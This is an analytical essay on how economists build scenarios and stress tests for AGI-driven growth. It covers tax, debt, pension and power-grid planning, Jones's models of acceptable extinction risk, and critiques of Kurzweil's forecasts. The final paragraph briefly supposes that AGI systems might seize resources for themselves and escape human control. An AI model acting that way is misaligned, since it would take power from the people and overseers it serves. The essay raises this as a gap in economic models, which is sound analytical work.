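A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability. A scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, whether or not they are likely. A stress test applies a scenario to a particular institution to see whether it would cope. For example, a bank regulator might work out which banks would run out of capital if house prices fell by 30 percent, without expecting such a fall.

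In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025), which charts US GDP per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. One path continues the historical trend of 1.9 percent growth a year, another shows a benign singularity that ends scarcity, and another shows human extinction. Wynne and Derr called both extreme paths hypothetical and saw "little empirical evidence" for giving them much weight. They thought it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would make people about 3 percent richer.

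In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey objected that no model, regression or spreadsheet lay behind either of the chart's extreme lines. That is fair, but Wynne and Derr did not offer the lines as forecasts. The chart's bigger weakness is that nobody could use it for a stress test. It shows only GDP per person, so a finance ministry couldn't use it to estimate the effects on wages, interest rates or tax revenue.

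In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) used scenarios with more economic detail. They were the first three of the futures he simulated with Suh, and they range from business as usual to AGI within five years. He gave each more than a 10 percent chance and compared planning for all three to holding a portfolio of investments. He advised governments to test their institutions against each scenario and to keep updating the odds. By October 2024 he had changed the fastest scenario to three to five years, according to *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute (JVI, 2024). In a talk to the European Systemic Risk Board, Korinek (2025) asked what organisations should do now if they knew AGI would arrive within one to five years.

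That question sets probability aside so that people can concentrate on consequences. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise at an International Monetary Fund workshop in December 2025. Around 50 participants assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual work by the early 2030s. They considered one scenario in which adoption was slow and uneven, and another in which it was rapid. They first worked out what would happen under current policies, then discussed what governments should change. Because AI had the same abilities in both scenarios, participants did not have to debate when AGI would arrive. The published results are qualitative, so a ministry would have to add its own numbers.

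Scenarios can also be useful when they stop well short of a singularity. RAND compared a "Tool World" of narrow AI systems with an "Agent World" that has AGI, and stressed that neither was a prediction. Its simulations suggest that embracing AI agents could raise annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. Over 20 years, adding that to 2 percent growth would make output roughly twice what it would otherwise have been.

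### When preparation is worth its cost

When preparation costs money, planners need to consider how likely an extreme scenario is. Suppose a measure costs c and avoids a loss of L if the scenario happens. If the scenario has probability p, the measure saves p × L on average, so it is worth buying when p is greater than c/L.

For example, a government could spend $5 billion on a system that can send money to any adult within weeks. If mass layoffs came, the system would prevent $250 billion of losses from loan defaults, evictions and closed businesses. The break-even probability of mass layoffs is 5/250, or 2 percent. An official who puts the chance above that, say at 3 percent, should buy the system even though it will probably never serve its main purpose.

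Two adjustments make the example more realistic. If the system works only half the time, it avoids $125 billion on average and the threshold rises to 4 percent. If it also saves $3 billion in ordinary recessions and natural disasters, its net cost is $2 billion and the threshold falls to 1.6 percent. Sceptics should therefore look first for measures that are useful even without a singularity.

The rule fails if L has no upper limit. As L grows, c/L approaches zero, so any measure passes, whatever it costs and however unlikely the scenario. The rule can then justify opposite policies, such as banning AI research if extinction counts as an infinite loss, or racing to build AGI if a missed singularity does.

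An invented value for the loss, L, is nearly as bad. If the true loss in the example were $25 billion instead of $250 billion, the threshold would be 20 percent instead of 2 percent. It helps to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify buying the system. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the $5 billion system is worth buying only if it would prevent at least $5 trillion of losses, about a sixth of annual US output, and it is hard to believe that faster payments would prevent that much.

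In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) does a calculation of this kind, basing L on the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it could be justified. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

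The loss stays finite because the basic calculation counts only people alive today. But the 1 percent risk and the effect of the spending are both guesses. If all the money could remove only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify spending about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile in most of the cases he tries.

### How much risk a growth explosion is worth

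Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had earlier asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for explosive growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent a year and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If δ is 1 percent, the risk costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. If δ is 2 percent, the risk costs 12 percent and society should stop at once.

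As people get richer they have more to lose, so v rises. With δ at 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and v rises slowly. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

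Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up", yet changing one to the other cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. His second model instead calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction that society should accept in return for AI's benefits, so he doesn't have to choose a value for the risk.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
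|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent, because well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's calibration, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Life today scores 6, and life with infinite consumption scores 7. If consumption would otherwise never grow, the jump from 6 to 7 would be worth a one-in-seven chance of extinction. After discounting, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in 14.

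If γ is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. With those values, a singularity justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does. A government deciding how much risk to accept therefore gains little from knowing whether output would become infinite.

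Longer lives make much more difference. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This benefit and the risk are both measured in years of life, and the benefit does not shrink as people get richer.

The answer also depends on how much weight society gives future people. If society hardly discounts the future and AI does not reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy an almost unlimited future. If AI instead halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because the longer lives add up over that future. Losses and gains both grow with the time horizon, which is another form of the problem of an unbounded L.

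Jones leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until safety research has reduced the risk. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would disagree, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Taxes and unemployment insurance

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, it collects 24 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues built for the Anthropic Institute, the labour share falls to about 45 percent and GDP is about a third higher than without AI. Revenue would fall to 21.8 percent of GDP, but the government would collect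 20 percent more than without AI. The extra revenue would cover about two fifths of the cost of fully compensating cognitive workers.

If the labour share fell by the same amount but GDP did not rise, revenue would be 9 percent lower. A ministry that tested this tax system only against explosive growth would therefore miss a case that is harder for it than a boom.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the main burden of taxation to move away from labour. They find that some reforms make sense now, while others would be counterproductive until AI systems are far more autonomous. Their longer study, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, considers relying on consumption taxes first and taxing AGI systems themselves later, once those systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources.

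The IMF workshop identified some measures that would help whether AI is adopted quickly or slowly. Governments could tax individuals' capital income more effectively and use AI to enforce existing tax laws, while avoiding blunt "robot taxes". Taxing AI profits is hardest for countries that buy AI services from abroad, because much of the profit arises outside their borders.

Wages fund unemployment insurance and determine who qualifies for it. If every unemployed person received half the average wage, contributions would have to rise from 2 percent of pay at 3.8 percent unemployment to 6.8 percent of pay at the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment. The higher rate would make people more expensive to employ just as machines were replacing them. Young people who had never had a job would usually get nothing.

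Wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job, would help displaced workers at any rate of growth. Retraining is less dependable because the new occupation may also be shrinking. Korinek suggests a small basic income that a government could increase if necessary. The small payment would add little to anyone's income, but it would show whether the government could get payments to everyone. In the United States, paying $10 a month to each of about 260 million adults would cost $31 billion a year, or around 0.1 percent of GDP. At $1,000 a month, it would cost around a tenth of GDP.

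### Public debt and pensions

Rapid growth would make existing public debt easier to repay, which can tempt governments to count on that growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* recalls that about 20 years ago the economist Arnold Kling compared the growth of US pension and health commitments with the possible growth of the economy. Kling thought the economy would have outgrown the commitments if output per person more than quintupled by 2025, which required growth of 8.4 percent a year. By the foundation's figures, output per person has risen by about 60 percent since 2005. A government that had borrowed in the expectation of a fivefold rise would now be in serious trouble.

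Even if the boom comes, interest rates may rise first. Suppose public debt equals 100 percent of GDP, the budget balances before interest payments, and the real interest rate and growth are both 2 percent. The debt ratio then stays constant. If investors start to expect a boom and the interest rate rises to 5 percent while growth stays at 2 percent, the ratio reaches 116 percent after five years. If the boom never comes and the rate stays at 5 percent, the ratio reaches 134 percent after ten years.

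This example assumes that the government pays the new rate on all its debt at once. In practice it pays more only as old bonds mature, so issuing longer-dated bonds early would protect it during the wait. Longer-dated bonds usually carry slightly higher interest, and that extra interest is the c in the break-even formula.

A 2 percent baseline does not show pension planners how growth in output can differ from growth in pay. In the extreme scenario, total labour income hardly rises, so a pension system funded by a fixed-rate tax on wages would collect almost no extra money. But wages in non-cognitive jobs, such as nursing and home care, are about a third higher. If pensions rose only in line with the system's revenue, they would buy about a quarter fewer hours of care.

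A public pension fund that owned shares in many countries would gain if income moved from workers to shareholders. It would lose money if AI fell short of expectations and share prices fell, but wages would probably hold up better then. Paying pensions partly from wages and partly from capital income therefore spreads the risk without requiring a forecast.

### Power and computing

Electricity planners have to act early because power lines and power stations take years to build. Suppose data centres use 5 percent of a region's electricity and their demand doubles every two years, while other demand stays flat. After six years, total demand will have risen by 35 percent. A utility that planned for 2 percent annual growth would have prepared for only 13 percent.

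Building too much power capacity is also expensive. If data centres stopped growing after two years, the region would need only 5 percent more electricity than at the start, and other customers might have to pay for idle power stations. Utilities can reduce both risks by securing land, permits and grid connections before they commit to construction. Stronger power lines are a safer investment than public stockpiles of AI chips, because electric cars and heating can use the lines if AI does not, while chips soon become obsolete.

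Private investors are already committing very large sums. Deutsche Bank's research institute expects that spending on data centres may reach $4 trillion by 2030 (Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Bank supervisors need to test two opposite scenarios. If AI disappoints, companies may default on loans for data centres. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that if AI instead spreads very fast, workers who lose their jobs may default on mortgages and other consumer debt.

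### Waiting for a trigger

A government can prepare a response, choose an observable trigger, and spend most of the money only if the trigger is met. This is a middle option between paying for full protection now and doing nothing.

Suppose a support programme costs $100 billion and would avoid a loss of $1 trillion in a scenario with a 5 percent chance. Paying for it all immediately isn't worthwhile, because the expected saving is only $50 billion. But if spending $5 billion on preparation lets the government spend the other $95 billion only if the scenario begins, the expected cost falls to $9.75 billion.

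A real trigger would sometimes be wrong. If this one detected 80 percent of crises in time and gave a false alarm in 10 percent of other cases, the average cost would be $17.8 billion and the average saving $40 billion. At that false alarm rate, the plan would pay for itself if the trigger detected at least about a third of crises in time.

Korinek recommends watching AI benchmarks, investment, adoption, productivity and the labour market. Benchmarks and investment give earlier warning but are weaker evidence of economic harm, so they are suitable triggers for inexpensive preparations. Expensive measures should wait until there is more direct evidence of harm. The thresholds below are illustrative.

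| Observed data | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on tests of real office work | Matches experienced staff on most tasks | Test the payment system and update the scenarios |
| Unemployment | Above 7% for six months | Extend benefits and begin wage insurance |
| Business labour share (52.7% in the third quarter of 2026) | Averages below 50% for a year | Move part of the tax burden from wages to consumption |
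| Signed contracts for data-centre power | Exceed planned capacity | Start building at sites that already have permits |

The trigger for unemployment benefits does not depend on whether AI caused the job losses. People who have lost their jobs need help whatever the cause, and economists might take years to agree on how many jobs AI had replaced. Using averages over several months also reduces the effect of estimates that statisticians later revise.

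The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically, but its rules suit recessions better than a lasting rise in unemployment. Under the basic federal rule, the share of covered workers claiming benefits must be at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If unemployment jumped and stayed high, the second condition would eventually fail and the extra benefits would stop. Planners would miss this flaw if they only used forecasts in which unemployment returns to normal.

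Triggers help only if the response is faster than the crisis. A government that can send payments within weeks can wait for monthly unemployment figures, but it needs to apply for permits before a power shortage begins. In the fastest explosions that Li and colleagues model, a response that takes a year would come too late even if it began at the first clear sign.

### The economists' open letter

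On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and the economist Ajay Agrawal released the statement "We Must Act Now" (MIT Stone Center, 2026). It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It calls for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. According to Axios, nearly 2,000 people signed it within days, including economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen.

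The statement contains no growth forecast, probability or specific policy, so people can sign it while expecting very different futures. Acemoglu signed, although he forecasts very small productivity gains. In the organisers' press release, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), he says AI needs redirecting so that it works for workers and society. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, declined to sign and instead published an edited version of the statement in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

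Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, says in the press release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This is a good argument for starting now on payment systems and power lines, which take years to build, but a weaker one for taxing AGI systems, which he and Lockwood leave for a later stage in their own work.

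## How singularity thinking distorts economic judgement

Planners can safely use an extreme scenario as long as they remember it is only a scenario. People often forget this in public debate, and the idea of a singularity invites several other mistakes, most of which start from something true.

### From better machines to a richer economy

One mistake is to treat evidence about AI's abilities as evidence about GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay on Kurzweil reconstructs the economic argument of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. According to this argument, incomes grow mainly because workers become more productive, which happens mainly because technology improves. Since an AGI could improve itself, technology should improve ever faster, and incomes should follow. But the argument uses "technology" in two senses: the technology that improves itself is AI, while the technology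 that makes workers productive includes tractors, warehouses and hospital equipment. Incomes would grow ever faster only if better AI also led to better farms, warehouses and hospitals.

AI can advance for some time without visibly affecting the wider economy. In an interview in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Korinek said that by some measures AI production has been growing by more than 2,000 percent a year, but that "from big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

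Moll and Imas think people make this mistake mainly because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. An engineer at an AI company whose work has sped up fourfold may expect a similar speedup everywhere, but software is only about 2 percent of US GDP.

The best defence of the inference is that AI might not have to spread very far. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that its model, GATE, needed surprisingly little automation. Even growth of 30 percent a year required AI to automate only 50 to 70 percent of tasks. If this is right, anyone who expects very capable AI can ignore most details of the rest of the economy. However, AI has to be doing those tasks, not just able to do them. The figures that Korinek and colleagues used for mid-2026 imply that people use AI for about 1.4 percent of all work.

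Davidson, Halperin and colleagues are careful to include the missing step in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, writing that abundant intelligence may greatly boost the economy if it is "deployed throughout the economy".

### Reading a date off a model

Hardly anyone expects infinite output, but the date at which a model produces it is easy to remember and repeat. Davidson and colleagues simulated a singularity in six years, but only when AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Korinek, one of the paper's four authors, told Cole that full automation of AI research might bring "a singularity, a really significant growth explosion" in only three years.

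In the interview, Korinek leaves out the 5 percent condition, halves the wait, and now uses "singularity" to mean a large but finite explosion. He may have had a different case in mind, such as automating research on chips as well as software, which would make the feedback much stronger. But someone who read the interview in September 2026 could easily conclude that the explosion might come by 2029. The three years start only when AI has taken over AI research, and the model doesn't predict when that will happen.

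Quoting such dates can still be reasonable. Most of the growth on a hyperbola comes just before the end, so the date of infinity is roughly the date of the explosion. But the date is a poor guide if something, such as a chip shortage, stops the loop early. In the six-year example, technology improves about 100-fold in the first three years and about 150,000-fold in the first five, and a forecaster who quotes "six years" has not said which of these to expect if the loop stops early.

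### Putting decisions off

Vinge thought that we must discard our models once superhuman intelligence arrives. Taken literally, this makes it pointless to study taxes, wages or ownership after that date, and tempting to leave them for later.

Arnold Kling reached a similar conclusion about two decades ago, but for more optimistic reasons. He wrote that future wealth would make trivial what economists worried about, including US external debt, the cost of Social Security and Medicare, and global warming. He predicted that the mountain of debt "will seem like a molehill by 2040". Vinge considered the future unknowable and Kling expected it to be rich, but a government could use either belief as an excuse to do nothing about pensions.

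Official budgeting shows a milder form of the same temptation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its baseline for the first time in February 2026. Including a modest gain is defensible, but CSIS is concerned that politicians are already counting on it to offset the damage from trade frictions and immigration restrictions, which will cost more than advertised if the gain never comes.

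Waiting does have some merit, because a law written today for the AI of 2040 would probably regulate the wrong things. Sceptics also limit how far ahead they look. The foundation's essay stops at 2035 because its author considers economic forecasts more than ten years ahead "more akin to hard science fiction than science", and Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080.

But a government can make some decisions early, without knowing what AI will invent. Suppose it could buy a tenth of the leading AI companies now. If their profits eventually reached 30 percent of GDP, the stake would earn 3 percent of GDP a year, and if the companies failed, the government would lose what it had paid. If it waits until the profits are certain, the share price will already reflect them.

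Property and taxes might mean nothing after a singularity. If so, today's decisions about them won't matter afterwards, so a government can base those decisions on the futures where property and taxes still matter.

### Kurzweil's record

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are now old enough to check. In the 2001 version of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which he described as the Federal Reserve's "speed limit". The foundation finds that growth has since exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived", but the deepest recession since the Great Depression came about seven years later.

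Kurzweil left the growth paragraph out of later reprints. *The Singularity Is Near* has no growth forecast of his own. It only repeats the World Bank's forecasts for the world, which were high because China and India were catching up with richer countries. The book's economics is therefore hard to check against what happened, except for its general expectation that income growth would accelerate, which has not occurred.

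Kling made the claim about debt, and it still has 14 years to run. If US public debt equals 100 percent of GDP and never grows in real terms, output must rise tenfold by 2040 to bring the debt down to 10 percent of GDP. That requires growth of about 18 percent a year, more than in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic. Progress so far has been poor. Even the foundation's figure of a 60 percent rise in output per person since 2005 is probably too high. It implies faster growth than the long-run trend, and its starting value of $44,000 appears to be in 2005 prices, so some of the rise is likely to be inflation.

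Kurzweil was much more accurate about computing, whose cost kept falling at roughly the pace he described. In 1963 MIT paid about $3.1 million for the IBM 7094 that he used as a student, and a smartphone costing a few hundred dollars is now hundreds of thousands of times more powerful. He also says that AGI is roughly on his original schedule, which sounds far less eccentric in 2026 than it did in 2005. But he wrongly expected the economy to keep pace. Jones points out that "we are not 100 million times more productive" than people in the 1970s, even though a desktop computer gives us 100 million times more transistors than they had.

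In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He thinks much of the missing growth is in free products that GDP leaves out. At the minimum wage, the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 would be worth $287 billion. He puts the benefit of all social media in 2019 at over $1 trillion, compared with $36.1 billion in advertising revenue.

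These sums are too small to make the forecast correct. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of US GDP in 2019. If all of that value had appeared since 2005, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. The method also exaggerates the gain, because it values an hour on Facebook at the minimum wage without subtracting the same value for the hour of television it replaced.

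Kurzweil's explanation is also a problem for Kling, because a government can't tax the pleasure people get from a free app. If the benefits of AGI take that form, they won't help pay down the public debt. The foundation suggests that companies could turn more of this value into taxable revenue by charging each customer a different price, though few customers would welcome that.

Growth could still accelerate, and the foundation proposes a simple way to recognise it, based on a statistical model of recent quarterly growth. One quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall far outside the model's 99 percent range, while a quarter at 5 percent would be unremarkable. An OpenAI employee known as Roon expects growth above 5 percent in 2027, but that could happen without being evidence of anything unusual. Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which the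 foundation quoted in January 2026, is a better test. However, the model is fitted to only about 20 quarters, and a rebound from a financial crisis or an epidemic could also produce a 10 percent quarter.

### What the extra output is for

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle asks what people would want the extra output from AI for, whereas most studies of AI and growth ask how much more the economy could produce. She argues that economic value comes from meeting human needs, and that growth comes from problems people still want solved.

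Coyle gives the example of a monk copying manuscripts in 1450. One illuminated manuscript took about two years, and all of Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books a year. The monk might have predicted that printing would become the main driver of economic growth. Printing did change the world, but today it makes up 0.5 percent of UK GDP, and electricity generation about 2 percent. Coyle expects AGI's share to shrink similarly as its products become cheap. She thinks value will move to human relationships, trust and things made by hand.

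This is the demand side of the weak-link argument, and it corrects forecasts that multiply today's spending by tomorrow's productivity. But a technology's share of GDP is a poor measure of its contribution. Electricity's share is small partly because electricity became so cheap, and most of its benefit appears in the industries that use it.

Most importantly, AGI combined with good robots might also do the jobs that displaced workers move to. The printing press put scribes out of work but could not do their new jobs. If people next want longer lives, larger houses or trips to the Moon, machines could supply them, so AI's share of the economy need not fall. Coyle's prediction therefore depends on how much people will pay for something because a person made or did it. Nobody has good evidence on that for a society with AGI.

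Growth could continue without satisfying many consumers. GDP includes investment, so it counts a chip factory that makes chips for more chip factories, as well as a billionaire's rocket. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 80. If output rises tenfold but nine tenths of it goes into new machines, consumption rises only to 100, so households consume just 25 percent more despite explosive growth. Coyle's question is therefore worth asking even if weak demand never limits growth.

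### Who pays the forecasters

AI companies benefit when people expect enormous growth, because that expectation leads investors to fund data centres. Korinek himself told Cole that the sums going into server farms would be "hard to justify if AI remained where it was last year".

Several of the economists who shape this debate now work for AI companies. Anthropic named Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia, among the founding hires of its institute. He had already joined the company's Economic Advisory Council (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). Jones, a senior fellow at Stanford's SIEPR, is on leave to work at the Anthropic Institute (SIEPR, *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*). He also co-leads the Federal Reserve's advisory group on productivity and jobs, which Anthropic says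 he does as an independent expert. Imas has joined Google.

Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports the main worries about this hiring. Brad Carson, a former university president, says that academics who moved to technology companies have sent him papers that their employers would not let them publish. Outsiders can't check this because he would not name the companies. He also chairs a political group that Anthropic funds. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks the prospect of a job can influence researchers who have not been hired. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

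The economists' conclusions do not closely match their employers' interests. Korinek talks of a possible singularity, but Jones, at the same company, expects modest effects for a decade or two, as Conversable Economist notes. Jones presented the weak-link results in February, before the company hired him. Imas considers double-digit growth extremely unlikely. It is also unclear which forecast would suit a company best, since predictions of vast growth attract investors but predictions of mass unemployment attract regulators. In July Google published a report finding that AI helps workers and does not replace them.

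An employer probably influences which questions its researchers study and which results they publish more than it influences their calculations. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker is automated and neglect other harms, such as worse jobs. She also warned that data on how people use a chatbot can't show whether their employer is about to redesign its work and cut their jobs.

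Readers can check the condition for explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' paper, regardless of who pays Korinek. They have more reason to be careful with a result that depends on a company's private data. The same standard should apply to sceptics, who have reputations to protect and, in Moll's case, $40,000 at stake.

### Assuming AGI away

Some people who worry about AI risk make the opposite complaint. They say training in economics makes it harder to think clearly about AGI, because economists learn to sort everything into labour and capital. Since AGI is not a person, they classify it as capital, like an injection-moulding machine. Yet an AGI could found a company, learn a new trade or run a laboratory, as ambitious people do.

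The complaint fits some work well. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate relies on early experiments and leaves out new techniques that might go far beyond them. The economists' survey forecasts also look suspicious because they stay modest even under rapid AI progress.

It does not fit economists as a whole. Jones opens his essay by asking what happens if machines "can perform every task a human can", and Restrepo, Korinek and Suh start from much the same assumption. Even Acemoglu expects serious disruption. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI is likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade.

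Economic models can treat AGI as capital without misrepresenting growth, as long as that capital can do everything workers do. Growth can then explode because labour is no longer scarce. The label matters more for who receives the income, because it implies that an owner collects whatever the AGI earns. That would be wrong for an AGI that earned and spent money for itself.

The critics also argue that the market for AGI could never reach equilibrium. More workers need not push wages down in the long run, since people keep finding new things for them to do, and products usually get cheaper as firms make more of them. AGI would have both properties. Suppose a digital worker costs $15,000 and produces $50,000 of output a year, and the cost falls by 20 percent each time the number of digital workers doubles. After five doublings, it costs about $4,900. If its output is still worth $50,000, firms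 have even more reason to build the next one.

This is a good description of how explosive growth could start, but it poses no problem for economists, because a market can have a price every day while the quantity keeps growing, as in any growth model. The critics need to show that the $50,000 would not fall as more digital workers were added. If land, energy or some human task ran short, each extra digital worker would produce less, and expansion would stop once its output no longer covered its cost. They reply that companies would redesign products around any scarce material, and that a brain runs on little more than sugar, water and oxygen. That suggests the final limits are distant, though redesigning the world's chip industry could still take many years.

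They are more convincing when they say that GDP is a poor measure of how much the world has changed. If regulation kept housing and medicine expensive, a cheap new technology could transform daily life but barely affect GDP. But anyone who makes this argument cannot consistently treat 30 percent GDP growth as the natural sign of AGI.

Their most serious objection concerns power. Economists usually study trade that benefits both sides, but history also includes conquest and slavery. Jones includes extinction in his calculations as a separate probability, but most models of wages and ownership assume that people will keep control of the machines they own. If AGI systems could seize resources for themselves, shareholders could lose out along with workers, contrary to forecasts that shareholders will grow rich while wages fall.
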